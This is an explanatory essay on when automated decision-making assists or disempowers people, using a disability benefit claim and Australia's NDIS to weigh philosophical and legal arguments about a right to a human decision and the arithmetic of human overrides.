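# When automated decision-making disempowers people: the line between assisting and replacing human decision-makers

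## What it means for a machine to assist, replace or disempower

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision, or to produce the output that in practice settles it. Judges consult such software when setting bail, doctors when reading scans, insurers when pricing or refusing cover, and welfare agencies when calculating benefits. Some of this software uses machine learning, which derives rules from patterns in past data, while some applies a fixed formula that a person could work through by hand. Software that only informs or advises a person who still makes the decision is usually called decision support.

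Whether a system assists or replaces people depends on who does the work. Disempowerment is different because it means that people lose the ability to understand, shape or contest decisions that matter to them. Studies of everyday chatbot use measure a narrower version of this. Payroll software replaced clerks who wrote cheques without taking away any employee's say in decisions, but a risk score that is officially only advisory can leave a claimant with nobody to argue with.

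### One benefit claim, four functions

Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis applies to a government agency for money to pay for help at home. She can cook and wash some weeks but not others. An official working alone collects her medical letters and interviews her, judges how much help she needs, decides the weekly amount and orders the payment.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), the engineers and psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated the four functions in that sequence. Under their framework, a designer can automate one function heavily and leave the next to a person.

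| Function | The official alone | The same function automated |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Requests letters, interviews the claimant | Software pulls hospital and tax records into a file |
| Analysing it | Weighs conflicting evidence about her needs | Software turns questionnaire answers into a score |
| Selecting a decision | Settles on a weekly amount | Software turns the score into an amount |
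| Carrying it out | Writes the letter, orders the payment | Software sends the letter and pays |

An agency might begin at the bottom of the table, with a computer that prints letters and makes payments. Next it might automate record collection, which saves the claimant some trips to the doctor. The official still reads the file and decides. Once software also produces the score, the official starts from an analysis they didn't do, and once it produces the amount, they may have little left to do except agree. Full automation removes the official from the claim.

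Each function can also be automated to different degrees. Parasuraman and his co-authors used a ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking and reports back less and less, until at level 10 it ignores the person entirely. If the software works out that our claimant should have 12 hours of help a week, at level 5 she gets them only when the official says yes, while at level 6 she gets them on Friday unless the official says no. The official has the same formal power to reject the award at both levels, but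 if a busy official does nothing, it takes effect only at level 6.

Some decisions leave no room for judgement. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to an Australian Senate committee, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) give the example of a benefit for everyone whose name appears on a database of citizens. A clerk or a computer can check the list and get the same answer. If the law restricted the benefit to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, somebody would have to evaluate that risk, and a system that did so would take over a discretion that the clerk checking the list never had. Our claimant's case contains both kinds of question, because her age is a matter of record but deciding how much help she reasonably needs takes judgement.

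Designers most easily automate more than they meant to at the analysis stage. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, compare several designs. One gives the decision-maker questions but no answers, and another lays out the evidence for and against each possibility without recommending any. The common design recommends an answer and then explains it, so the person starts from the machine's conclusion and reasons backwards. Holmberg and colleagues think this tends to turn a decision-maker into a passive supervisor. Even an official who writes down an amount before seeing the machine's has to reconcile two separate analyses afterwards. The researchers' argument is conceptual, with no new experiment behind it, and they accept high automation where stakes are low or time is short.

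### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents mostly use a cruder vocabulary. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot complete a decision unless that person acts. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself but the person watches and can step in. People are *out of the loop* when nobody takes part in individual decisions, though somebody designed the system and somebody may audit it. In the benefit claim, an official who must approve each amount is in the loop, and a supervisor who watches a screen of outgoing payments and can halt one is on the loop.

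Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, matched these arrangements to kinds of decision. Leaving people out suits quick, standardised, frequent decisions in a well-defined setting where a mistake does little harm. Complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical stakes need a person in or on the loop, and decisions that require high transparency should stay with people. A benefit claim fits both the routine and the high-stakes descriptions, because the agency handles thousands of similar files but the decision determines whether the claimant can wash this week.

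A worse defect of the vocabulary is that it describes a person's position in the decision process but not what the person can do there. European data protection law tries to repair this by applying its main limits to solely automated decisions, those in which no person had a *meaningful* part.

### Signing a decision that is already fixed

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for about 750,000 people, provides a real example to compare with the invented claim. At present, software helps to draft and cost a support plan, and a staff member can amend the draft. Under a new planning model, an assessor interviews the participant and the results go into a needs-assessment tool called I-CAN, which generates the budget. Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, reported that a director told staff of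 the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme, in an internal briefing that the generated plan is "not a recommendation". The official can accept the assessment behind it or ask for a new one, but cannot change the amount.

The NDIA gives a different account in *a new way of planning*, where it says that real people will always approve plans. The sequence in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning* fits both accounts. An assessor submits a report, the agency uses it to set a total budget, and the participant receives both documents. People gather the information and a person approves the plan, but software does much of the work in between. An agency spokesperson told Lyons that this was not an automated system, because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and her colleagues answer that involving a human makes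 a system less automated only if that human has real power over the outcome. They seem to be right about who sets the budget, although the assessor keeps real influence over the information used to set it.

The official has lost the power of *override*, the choice to decide against the machine's recommendation. Officials can still ask for a new assessment, but this is a weaker power because the tool sets the next budget too. It might still matter a good deal if officials used it often. If they almost never do, their approval will be a *nominal review*, a formal human step that rarely or never changes the machine's output. Nobody can yet say which will happen, because the new planning starts on 1 April 2027.

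Since November 2025, a mandatory tool has classified older Australians' eligibility for aged care funding from data that human assessors collect. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, many people who asked for reassessment after their health had worsened received a lower level of support, and the assessors could not override the tool. The department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill requiring the tool to support professional judgement, not replace it, but the lower house had not yet passed it when iTnews reported.

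A time limit can determine an outcome without any scoring. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) describes a rule under which a request for an unscheduled reassessment counts as refused if the agency has not decided it within 90 days. Suppose our claimant's condition worsens and she files such a request, but no official considers it in that time. Her request is then refused. The department gives a fair reason for the rule, which is that a refusal carries review rights and participants need not keep reapplying. But if the law treated undecided requests as granted, the same inaction would have produced the opposite result, so whoever wrote the default had more effect on her claim than the official responsible for it.

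Suppose instead that the official is free to change the amount. The tool proposes 12 hours of help, but a specialist's letter in the file describes relapses that call for 30. An official who approves the 12 hours may be showing *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The bias can also lead to omissions, as when an official doesn't check for a risk of falls because the tool raised no warning. In a bad workplace, automation bias is hard to distinguish from ordinary prudence. If accepting the figure takes one click and changing it takes a memo and a supervisor's consent, an official with a full caseload has good reason to accept it.

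Years of approving a tool's recommendations may lead to *deskilling*, in which people who rely on a machine lose the ability to do the task unaided. An official who has not worked out a support budget from raw evidence since the tool arrived still has the right to override it but no longer has much basis for doing so.

Approval can also go wrong when everyone is competent and attentive. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that a person can authorise a commitment without having examined the grounds for it, because caveats are lost as an analysis is passed along. In the benefit claim, an assessor might note that the interview fell in a good week and that needs vary widely. A summary shortens this to "moderate, variable needs", and the budget form shows the approving official only "moderate". Hill writes about company executives and offers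 a theory without new data. He also points out that human analysts and advisers separated authorisers from their evidence long before AI did.

### Three parties who can lose power

The claim that automated decision-making disempowers people involves the official who decides, the claimant whose case the official decides, and the public the agency acts for. Arguments about automation often go wrong because one side is talking about the official and the other about the claimant.

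Speed is the simplest case. If the tool decides a claim in two days instead of three months, and gets it about right, the claimant gains because she gets help sooner and can plan around it. The official's job has shrunk to confirming that a form is complete, which is a loss to the official but may not be to anyone else. Officials hold discretion for the sake of claimants and the public, and some use it badly. A claimant who was assigned a harsh official under the old system might be glad that officials no longer have that discretion.

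The same change can also both help and harm one party. Lyons reported the NDIA's view that the new model will reduce human error and spare participants the time and money they now spend collecting medical evidence. But a senior manager also told staff that they would not have to consider independent medical evidence when developing a plan. The claimant therefore saves the cost of a specialist's report but loses one of her few ways of shaping the result. She may also have less power to contest it. The tribunal that hears NDIS appeals can now amend a plan directly, but according to legal advice relayed at the briefing, under the new model it could only order the agency to assess again. In the year to June 2025, people brought 7,132 new cases to that tribunal, and the agency's decision changed in 73% of them. Given those figures, weaker appeals seem to me a larger loss for participants than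 the loss of the official's power to adjust a draft.

The public exercises its power through Parliament. Brennan and colleagues objected that the bill, as introduced, would let the agency's chief executive use computer programs for actions that involve discretion or evaluative judgement, and would let a minister add further kinds of decision without a new act. They knew of no precedent for that breadth in Australian law. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) gives a milder account, in which computers handle administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. It also reports an amendment that requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIA's *Securing the NDIS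 for future generations* (2026). A week's notice helps the public understand a system but gives them very little chance to shape it. Voters may also benefit if uniform budgets treat like cases alike and help contain the scheme's cost.

### Meehl's finding and Weizenbaum's objection

Two older books still frame the dispute over whether any of this is a loss that matters. One is *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), in which the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared trained clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas, on outcomes such as success in training and reoffending after parole. The formulas matched or beat the clinicians in all but one of about twenty studies. This challenges the assumption, which Brennan and colleagues generally make, that a human is better placed to assess an individual case. But it does not settle our claimant's benefit claim,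 because Meehl could check each forecast against a later event, such as whether a parolee reoffended. No later event reveals how many hours of help she reasonably needed, since the answer depends partly on what a society thinks it owes her.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that some tasks should not be given to computers even if computers can do them. His objection does not depend on how often computers make mistakes, so more accurate software would not remove it. If Weizenbaum was right about decisions like the claimant's, using a tool to set her budget would have wronged her even if the tool made no errors, and his defenders have to explain what that wrong is.

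## Moral arguments for and against a right to a human decision

Defenders of a *right to a human decision* try to identify the wrong that Weizenbaum left unexplained. They claim that a human being must make certain decisions about a person, however accurate the machine. Most complaints about automated decisions, by contrast, are partly about mistakes. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she lost out on federal housing assistance. The mistake was found only when one person investigated. Accurate records would have got her the housing with no human involved.

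To separate the two complaints, suppose the machine gets more cases right than the official it replaces. An argument that fails under this assumption is only an argument for better software. Some questions, such as how much help our claimant with multiple sclerosis needs, have no later event to check the answer against. For those, "right" can mean the answer a panel of experts would reach with plenty of time.

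The right also has to apply at a particular stage of the decision. People choose a system's training data and decide what it will predict, so nearly every machine decision has some human element. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concludes that the right is meaningful only if it requires human judgement after the machine has classified the person. He reads Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the best-known legal version of the right, as requiring this.

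### Judges who could be judged

Two American law professors, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, accept the accuracy test in advance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) they expect the usual defence of human judgement, that people catch errors machines miss, to wear thin as machines improve. They rest their own case on democratic equality:

1. In a democracy, people rule themselves as equals.
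2. When one of them judges another, they stay equals only if their roles could be reversed, so that the judge is liable to be judged in turn.
3. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison.
4. So a machine that judges people breaks this equality, even if its verdicts are good.

Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a stranger of theft knows that strangers might one day decide the juror's own case. More accurate software would still not face that prospect. The two professors suggest, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

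Many human judges also have trouble meeting the second premise. A senior judge is very unlikely to face a drugs charge, and a rich official may never need a means-tested benefit. If a remote possibility of role reversal is enough, the premise is easy to meet, but if the possibility has to be realistic, many current judges fail to meet it. Our claimant is better placed than most people, because the official who reads her file could also fall ill.

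A defender of automated decisions might reply that legislators are subject to the tools they adopt for everybody, as when a tax algorithm assesses the minister who approved it. This restores some reciprocity, but only between the citizen and whoever made the general rule. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are concerned with whoever judges the particular case, which is why their argument is much more persuasive about criminal verdicts than about tax bills.

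### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Susienka looks for the wrong in the relationship between the two people. She starts from *recognition respect*, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people can claim as moral agents, whatever they have achieved.

1. Every person has a claim to recognition respect.
2. Some decisions could upend a person's life, and some decision-makers have a duty to that person in particular, as a doctor has to a patient or a judge to a defendant. In such cases respect requires someone to *bear the moral weight*, which means making the decision their own while aware of what it will do to this person.
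3. An AI system cannot do this, because it has no self-awareness and does not share the human vulnerability that makes compassion possible.
4. So leaving such a decision to an AI system denies the person respect, even when the decision is correct.

This argument also holds even if the automated system is accurate. Susienka considers a court that uses AI to sentence everyone by the same unbiased standard. The court would treat all defendants alike, but no judge would have recognised any of them as an equal in a vulnerable position.

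Huq doubts that people reliably give one another this recognition. In mass systems such as welfare, a claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may simply dislike her. An impersonal machine could spare her this experience. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, reportedly found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison: Susienka compares automated decisions with those of an attentive judge, while Huq compares them with those of an overworked clerk. If Susienka is right about what respect requires, an agency that gives its officials six minutes per file has failed its claimants even before it buys any software. Meeting her standard would therefore cost more than simply keeping a human in the process. She also accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment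 might prefer an AI judge, and she would let them have one. On this view, the claim to a human decision belongs to the person being judged, who can give it up.

Susienka also objects that statistical systems judge people by what is true of others like them. She writes that probability reveals nothing about an individual case, but this cannot be right, because a surgeon who tells a patient that one in fifty people die during an operation has told that patient something important. Huq points out that governments require seat belts and vaccinations based on evidence about whole populations, that human officials generalise too, and that designers can give a machine facts about the individual.

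He does find a narrower version of the objection plausible, which he explains with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, believes the screen is blue, and so does a friend who walks past and sees it. Both are probably right, but only the friend would have believed otherwise if the screen had been another colour. Now suppose a court punishes people on evidence like the owner's, such as the crime rate where they live. Obeying the law would not protect anyone, because the evidence would be the same either way, so the punishment would not deter. This supports a demand for individual evidence when an institution blames someone for a past act, as in a criminal verdict or an accusation of benefit fraud, but it does not apply to forecasts. Huq adds that deterrence is the state's interest and not the individual's,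 though an innocent person convicted on a neighbourhood's crime rate would surely feel that they also had an interest in being judged on individual evidence.

Susienka argues that the people who hand the decision over also lose something. A judge who has to pronounce a long sentence on the man in front of her keeps facing the question of whether the law is just, but she can stop asking if software pronounces it. Following the philosopher John Dewey, Susienka thinks democracy depends on citizens who feel effective responsibility for their society, and she fears that the habit of outsourcing decisions will erode this feeling.

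This is a weaker reason for a *right* than her first argument. If a machine would keep some innocent defendants out of prison, the moral development of judges is a poor reason to refuse it. The loss to the public is more serious, because a cruel statute may last longer if nobody has to see its effects. But people could learn a good deal about those effects by studying a sample of cases, without deciding every one.

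### Following the law and merely matching it

Judges disagree with one another to a degree that is hard to defend. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a study of the American asylum system in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although the system allocated cases at random. They call this unwanted variation noise. Sunstein argues that an algorithm would remove it, because the same code gives the same answer to identical cases. The law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed letting AI replace judges once its written opinions persuade a panel of legal experts at least as well as human opinions do. In his view, how the AI produced those opinions doesn't matter.

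Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, takes on this position where it looks best. He adopts a deliberately thin idea of the rule of law that leaves out democracy and human rights. It asks for clear, public and stable rules, and for *congruence*, meaning that officials decide cases by the rules they have announced. Machines ought to be good at congruence. His doubt about them can be set out in five steps:

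1. The rule of law requires official decisions to match the announced law.
2. The main point of this is to respect people's *rational autonomy*, their ability to step back from their inclinations, weigh reasons and act on their own conclusions.
3. Whether a decision shows this respect can depend on how the official reached it as well as on what it was.
4. Only a decision-maker that has rational autonomy can fully respect the rational autonomy of others.
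5. So an AI judge falls short of the rule of law even if all its rulings match the law.

Tasioulas's argument depends on its fourth step, which he introduces as a question. A deep-learning system may issue rulings that fit the law even though nothing inside it corresponds to a legal rule. In that case, the system isn't following the law, and higher accuracy would only make its rulings fit the law more closely.

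Tasioulas argues that process matters, using the example of choosing a life partner. People have reason to make this decision themselves, even if a wise parent or a government data analyst would choose better. The example counts against Volokh's indifference to process, but it doesn't easily apply to courts. Someone choosing a partner is deciding about her own life, whereas a litigant never makes the ruling, whether the judge is a person or a machine.

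The asylum figures are also a problem for the fourth step. An applicant assigned to the 5% judge faces someone fully able to weigh reasons, but she can't plan her life around the law, because the outcome depends so heavily on random assignment. If the rule of law exists to serve her rational autonomy, consistent software might serve it better than that judge. Tasioulas allows for this kind of trade-off. He says that even if only people could realise the value he describes, that would not settle whether to permit automation in a given setting. He also warns that the public would gradually lose legal expertise if judges stopped deciding real cases, because that is how they maintain their legal reasoning. Fewer people would then be able to tell when the machine gets the law wrong.

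### Explaining a decision and answering for it

Suppose our claimant receives a letter awarding her 12 hours of help a week, and she asks why. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026), a law professor at Fordham University, separates several things the claimant might want: the facts and logic that actually produced the figure, a justification for it, and some way to check that the justification isn't a cover for different reasons. Cox calls an explanation whose stated justification matches the actual reasons an *aligned explanation*.

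The argument for human decisions is that the state owes an aligned explanation to anyone on whom it places a serious burden. Modern machine-learning systems cannot supply one, because nobody can translate their internal workings into reasons that a claimant could follow. A human official can give such an explanation, so a human official must decide.

Our claimant would want reasons even if the 12 hours were correct. She needs them to judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble and to know which changes in her health would affect the award.

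Huq answers that governments often give no reasons for their decisions. Police officers stop people in the street, trial judges overrule objections and the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, mostly without explanation. To a defendant with no legal training, the criminal courts are as opaque as any algorithm. He also thinks that machine decisions have reasons, which designers supplied when they chose the data and the target. Huq's examples show that the law often lets officials give no reasons, but they are a weak argument for withholding reasons from a disabled woman about whether she gets help to wash. The designers' reasons explain why the agency uses a score, but not why her score was 12.

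On another version of the argument, somebody must be able to answer for the decision, which means taking questions about it, correcting it and accepting blame. This requires less insight into the software, since ministers answer for the work of thousands of clerks whose thoughts they can't inspect. It also doesn't require a person to decide every case, because a named executive could answer for a tool. But whoever is responsible for a decision must have the power to correct it. Under the new NDIS model, the official who approves a budget can't alter the amount, so they could perhaps explain it to the participant but couldn't correct it.

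### Huq's case for better machines

Huq first rejects accuracy as a ground for the right, arguing that machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks both can do. He sees a serious problem when a tool's errors fall more heavily on one racial group, but argues that human decisions can have the same bias and more errors overall. He is also not persuaded by the value of taking part in a hearing, because the wish for a human listener may be a habit that the next generation won't share. Some people want a human to decide because they hope for mercy, but he argues that mercy is by definition something nobody can claim as a right.

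He takes Taylor's case more seriously, because she had information that the system lacked. But he answers that human review creates errors as well as removing them. Suppose a tool refuses 1,000 claims and is wrong about 50. A reviewer reads them all, reverses 80% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly reverses 10% of the right ones. The reviewer corrects 40 errors but makes 95 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 105.

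The figures are invented, but Huq cites real cases of the same pattern. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple formula, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Two other studies found that predictions became less accurate when officers overrode offenders' risk scores. Huq's point applies equally to the NDIS tribunal, whose record shows that appeals often change outcomes but not whether the changes are improvements.

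Counting errors is not enough, because they differ in kind. In the invented example, review prevents 40 wrong refusals but causes 95 wrong awards. The review is worth having if leaving a disabled person without care is more than about two and a half times as bad as paying somebody who doesn't qualify. Huq is right that wrong reversals have victims. A wrongly paid claim uses money that could have gone to someone in need, and releasing a dangerous defendant can lead to a violent crime. But how to weigh the two kinds of error is a moral question, and the answer might be different for bail and for benefits.

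One could limit review to people whom the machine has refused, perhaps only those who narrowly missed the threshold, but Huq expects this to go wrong as well. Besides the Catherine Taylors, "Elizabeth Taylors" whose claims the machine correctly refused will also appeal, and the reviewer will have trouble telling them apart. Whether someone appeals may depend more on wealth and education than on the merit of their claim. Huq also argues that a human has nothing to add where the law lists the relevant facts in advance, as a speed limit does. This seems to overlook disputes about whether the facts are right. A fixed speed limit stops a driver from pleading an unusual reason for hurrying, but the driver can still say that it was somebody else's car, which is the sort of complaint Taylor had.

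Huq would audit the tool and improve its data instead of correcting the individual case. He even holds that whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed matters more than whether it classified her correctly. Fixing the system may well be a sensible use of a limited budget, but it offers little to a person who needs somewhere to live during the audit.

The remaining argument for the right concerns power. Machine decisions are cheap and don't need people to make them, so a government can make many more. Huq accepts that requiring a human might usefully slow down something like lethal drone strikes. The philosopher John Danaher raises a concern of this kind about *algocracy*, in which algorithms structure and limit the public's part in government. Huq shares some of the concern but doubts that scattered individuals, each invoking a personal right, could do much against a state or a large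 company.

He proposes a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision* instead. At a minimum, the tool must not be trained on flawed data and must meet the industry's usual standards. He leaves for later work exactly what the right would require on due process, privacy and equality. He would also keep machines out of some decisions. He thinks they suit predictions with plenty of past data and a measurable outcome, but not questions with an ethical component. Our claimant's budget depends on what counts as reasonable help, which is partly an ethical question, so the leading critic of the right would, for now, leave her case with a person. But he excludes machines for technical reasons, and Cox observes that they have since learned to imitate moral reasoning. That makes the boundary look less secure than it did in 2020.

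In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, generalises Huq's position. He argues that if people are entitled to good decisions, and machines sometimes decide better, then insisting on a human sometimes gives people less than they are entitled to. He expects people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. Some already prefer them. eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers with an automated tool, and customers who have used it are apparently more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute. Many people waiting years for a hearing might also prefer a machine decision.

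This argument gets stronger under the accuracy test, but its conclusion depends on what "better" means. If it means only more accurate, Coglianese has assumed that Susienka and Tasioulas are wrong. But if a better decision also requires recognition and a proper process, they could accept a right to one and say that in some cases only a human can make it.

### Uncertainty about what "better" means

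Cox thinks both camps overlook *normative uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do even when the facts are known. A self-driving car might predict exactly who will die if it swerves and who will die if it doesn't, but its designers could still be unsure whether it should swerve.

Take a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. Software has given her a reliable forecast of the risk. She thinks it 60% likely that detention is right whenever it prevents more harm than it causes, and 40% likely that jailing an unconvicted person on a forecast is a grave wrong. Say that detention is 10 points better than release if the first view is true, and 50 points worse if the second is. The expected value of detaining him is then (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 50) = −14. A judge who takes the stakes into account releases him, although she thinks the view that favours detention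 is more likely to be correct. (The numbers are made up, and philosophers dispute whether two moral theories can share one scale.)

Her written opinion will probably say that a forecast cannot justify jailing an unconvicted man, a view she thinks is more likely false than true. Her actual reasons were good and she knew what they were, but her explanation isn't aligned with them. Cox argues that this happens often when judges respond rationally to moral doubt, so the demand for aligned explanations gives no reason to prefer even a well-behaved human judge. But a judge could publish her doubts and her arithmetic. If so, the gap between reasons and explanation has more to do with how courts write opinions than with any limit on human beings, and it could close if the custom changed.

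The same example is also a problem for Huq and Coglianese. To build a tool, somebody usually has to fix its objective in advance. A designer with the judge's doubts might pick the likelier moral view, and the tool would then detain everyone in this position, with an expected loss of 14 points each time. Picking one view can also fail when two options are equally good on that view. The tool may then choose the option that is wrong on the rejected view, even though avoiding it would sacrifice nothing on the chosen one.

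A designer could instead build the 60/40 split into the tool, and Cox notes that AI researchers are already working on systems that treat their own objectives as uncertain. Her criticism therefore applies more to tools with a single fixed goal than to machines in general. She would rather ask whether people should resolve a moral doubt with one rule for thousands of cases or consider it again in each case. For self-driving cars she favours the rule, since nobody can deliberate in the second before a crash and human drivers rely on rules of thumb anyway. Courts, however, may exist partly to confront hard cases one at a time. Cox has no general answer, and she warns that the two methods can produce conflicting results.

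### The professional who relies on the tool

Decision support can also reduce the autonomy of the person who still decides. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) divide the autonomy of skilled professionals within their own field into competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements, and authenticity, which means that the values behind those judgements are the professional's own.

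Their argument about competence starts with how people use tools. A skilled user works without thinking about the tool until something feels wrong, then stops and examines it. Damage to a shovel is easy to see. A radiologist running an MRI scanner can see that a patient has failed to hold their breath, knows that the image will be inaccurate, and pauses the scan. AI systems seldom give such warnings. A wrong output can look just like a right one and come with high stated confidence. The professional knows the system's general accuracy but has no good way to tell which cases need a second look, so some trust the tool too much and others too little.

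People may also lose the skill over time. Financial professionals told one researcher that as they relied more on decision support, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. In another study, students who had used an AI tool to give feedback on one another's work gave shorter and more generic feedback once they no longer had the tool. That study did not follow them for long, so it is better evidence of dependence than of lost skill. Buijsman and colleagues also worry about lost confidence, because a doctor who no longer trusts her own diagnosis is less likely to reject a bad suggestion.

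Values could shift unnoticed in the same way. If a needs-assessment tool scores washing and cooking but has no field for loneliness, an official who uses it for years may stop thinking of loneliness as a need without ever deciding that it isn't one.

A more accurate tool would improve the professional's decisions, but the professional would still be unable to tell when to distrust it. Whether this loss is worth preventing depends on the skill. Buijsman and colleagues don't mind much if a programmer forgets how to write code unaided, as long as the programmer can build more with an AI assistant than they could before. Giving up autonomy in a small task can increase it in a larger one. They think losing control over one's judgements and values is much worse.

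Delegating can be an exercise of autonomy, and Huq's discussion of lawyers helps to show when. American defendants have a right to choose their own counsel. He reads this as protecting their choice of who will act for them, more than any interest in taking part personally. A defendant who hires a lawyer stops speaking for himself in court, but few people would say he has lost his autonomy, because he chose the lawyer, she works towards his goals, and he can dismiss her. Our claimant would be delegating in this sense if she used an AI assistant to prepare her appeal. The agency's budget tool is more like the judge than the lawyer, because the claimant didn't choose it, can't dismiss it and has no say in its goals.

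The official's situation is less clear. If she may use the tool for routine files and set it aside for hard ones, she is delegating. If her managers require her to use it, they are the ones delegating, and she loses some control over her work. She can also lose that control without any such requirement, if relying on the tool erodes her skills. Even if she chooses freely to use it, her choice doesn't settle the matter for the claimant, because officials hold their authority on behalf of other people and aren't free to give it away.

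### Where each argument draws the line

Only some of these authors discuss human review directly, so parts of the last column are inferences from their arguments.

| Argument | Who loses without a human | Decisions it reserves for people | Would human review of a machine's output be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role reversal (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson) | The person judged and the public | Criminal verdicts above all | Yes, if the reviewer really judges the case |
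| Moral weight (Susienka) | The person judged, the decision-maker and the public | Grave decisions about liberty, health or relationships | Only if the reviewer makes the decision their own |
| Rule of law (Tasioulas) | The person judged and the public | Court rulings | Yes, if the judge reaches the ruling by applying the law |
| Explanation and answerability | The person judged and the public | Serious burdens imposed by the state | Yes, if the reviewer can explain the result and change it |
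| Calibration (Huq) | Nobody, where machines suit the task | Ethical questions and those without good data | It often adds errors, and audits are better |
| Better decisions (Coglianese in The Regulatory Review) | Nobody, if the machine decides better | Whatever people do better, including basic value choices | Only where it improves decisions |
| Scope of choice (Cox) | Anyone bound by a moral rule fixed too early | Perhaps hard cases in court | Only if the reviewer can reopen the moral question |
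| Professional autonomy (Buijsman and colleagues) | The decision-maker | Skilled judgements that people must still be able to make or check | Yes, if the reviewer keeps the skill and can tell when the tool fails |

Among those who want a human involved, Susienka is the most doubtful about human review. She expects reviewers to give in to psychological and institutional pressure to agree with the machine. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for a system they only partly control. She leaves the exact list of protected decisions to public deliberation.

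None of these arguments requires a human to check whether someone's name is in a database of citizens, though people should be able to get false records corrected. By contrast, Susienka would want a person to decide our claimant's support budget because it affects the claimant's health and daily life, and Huq would want this because the decision involves an ethical judgement. Neither would be satisfied with an official who can only approve the tool's figure.

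Bail divides them more sharply. Huq would let a machine predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if it predicts better than a person. But how much risk justifies locking up someone whom no court has convicted is a moral question. When a tool turns its risk score straight into "detain" or "release", its designers or the legislature have already answered that question by choosing the threshold.

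## Formal models of delegation and override

In the example of the 1,000 refused claims, human review added more errors than it removed. Whether a human veto helps depends partly on how many errors it adds and removes, at least where each case has a right answer that somebody can eventually check.

### Counting overrides

Suppose a machine makes a yes-or-no recommendation in 1,000 cases and gets 850 right. A reviewer reads them all and overrides 100. Because there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects an error or creates one. If 60 of the 100 overridden recommendations were wrong, the number of correct decisions rises to 850 + 60 − 40 = 870. If the reviewer picked the 100 at random, only about 15 would be wrong, because the machine errs 15% of the time, and the number of correct decisions would fall to about 850 + 15 − 85 = 780. So if both kinds of error are equally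 bad, overriding helps only when more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

That is difficult because errors make up only 15% of the cases, so the reviewer has to find a group in which they are more than three times as common. It also gets harder as machines improve. The successful reviewer above overrode 40% of the machine's errors (60 of 150) and just under 5% of its right answers (40 of 850). If the machine got 950 cases right, the same rates would mean overriding 20 errors and about 45 right answers, so the veto would do harm.

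| Machine's right answers | Who overrides | Errors corrected | New errors | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | Skilled reviewer | 60 | 40 | 870 |
| 850 | Someone choosing at random | 15 | 85 | 780 |
| 950 | The same skilled reviewer | 20 | 45 | 925 |

A veto could therefore be useful when an agency first buys a tool but harmful after an upgrade, even if the reviewer's skill hasn't changed. This assumes that the better machine's remaining errors are about as easy to spot, which they may not be. Reviewing the refused claims did harm for the same reason, since only 5% of the refusals were wrong.

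*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) applies the same accounting to AI models that overrule a majority vote on mathematics questions. The change in accuracy is the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced, divided by the number of cases. The paper also covers questions with more than two possible answers, where an override can replace one wrong answer with another. If our claimant needs 30 hours of help and an official raises the tool's figure from 12 to 20, the award is still wrong. On such questions, overrides can improve accuracy even if fewer than half of them reach the right answer, as long as they correct more errors than they introduce.

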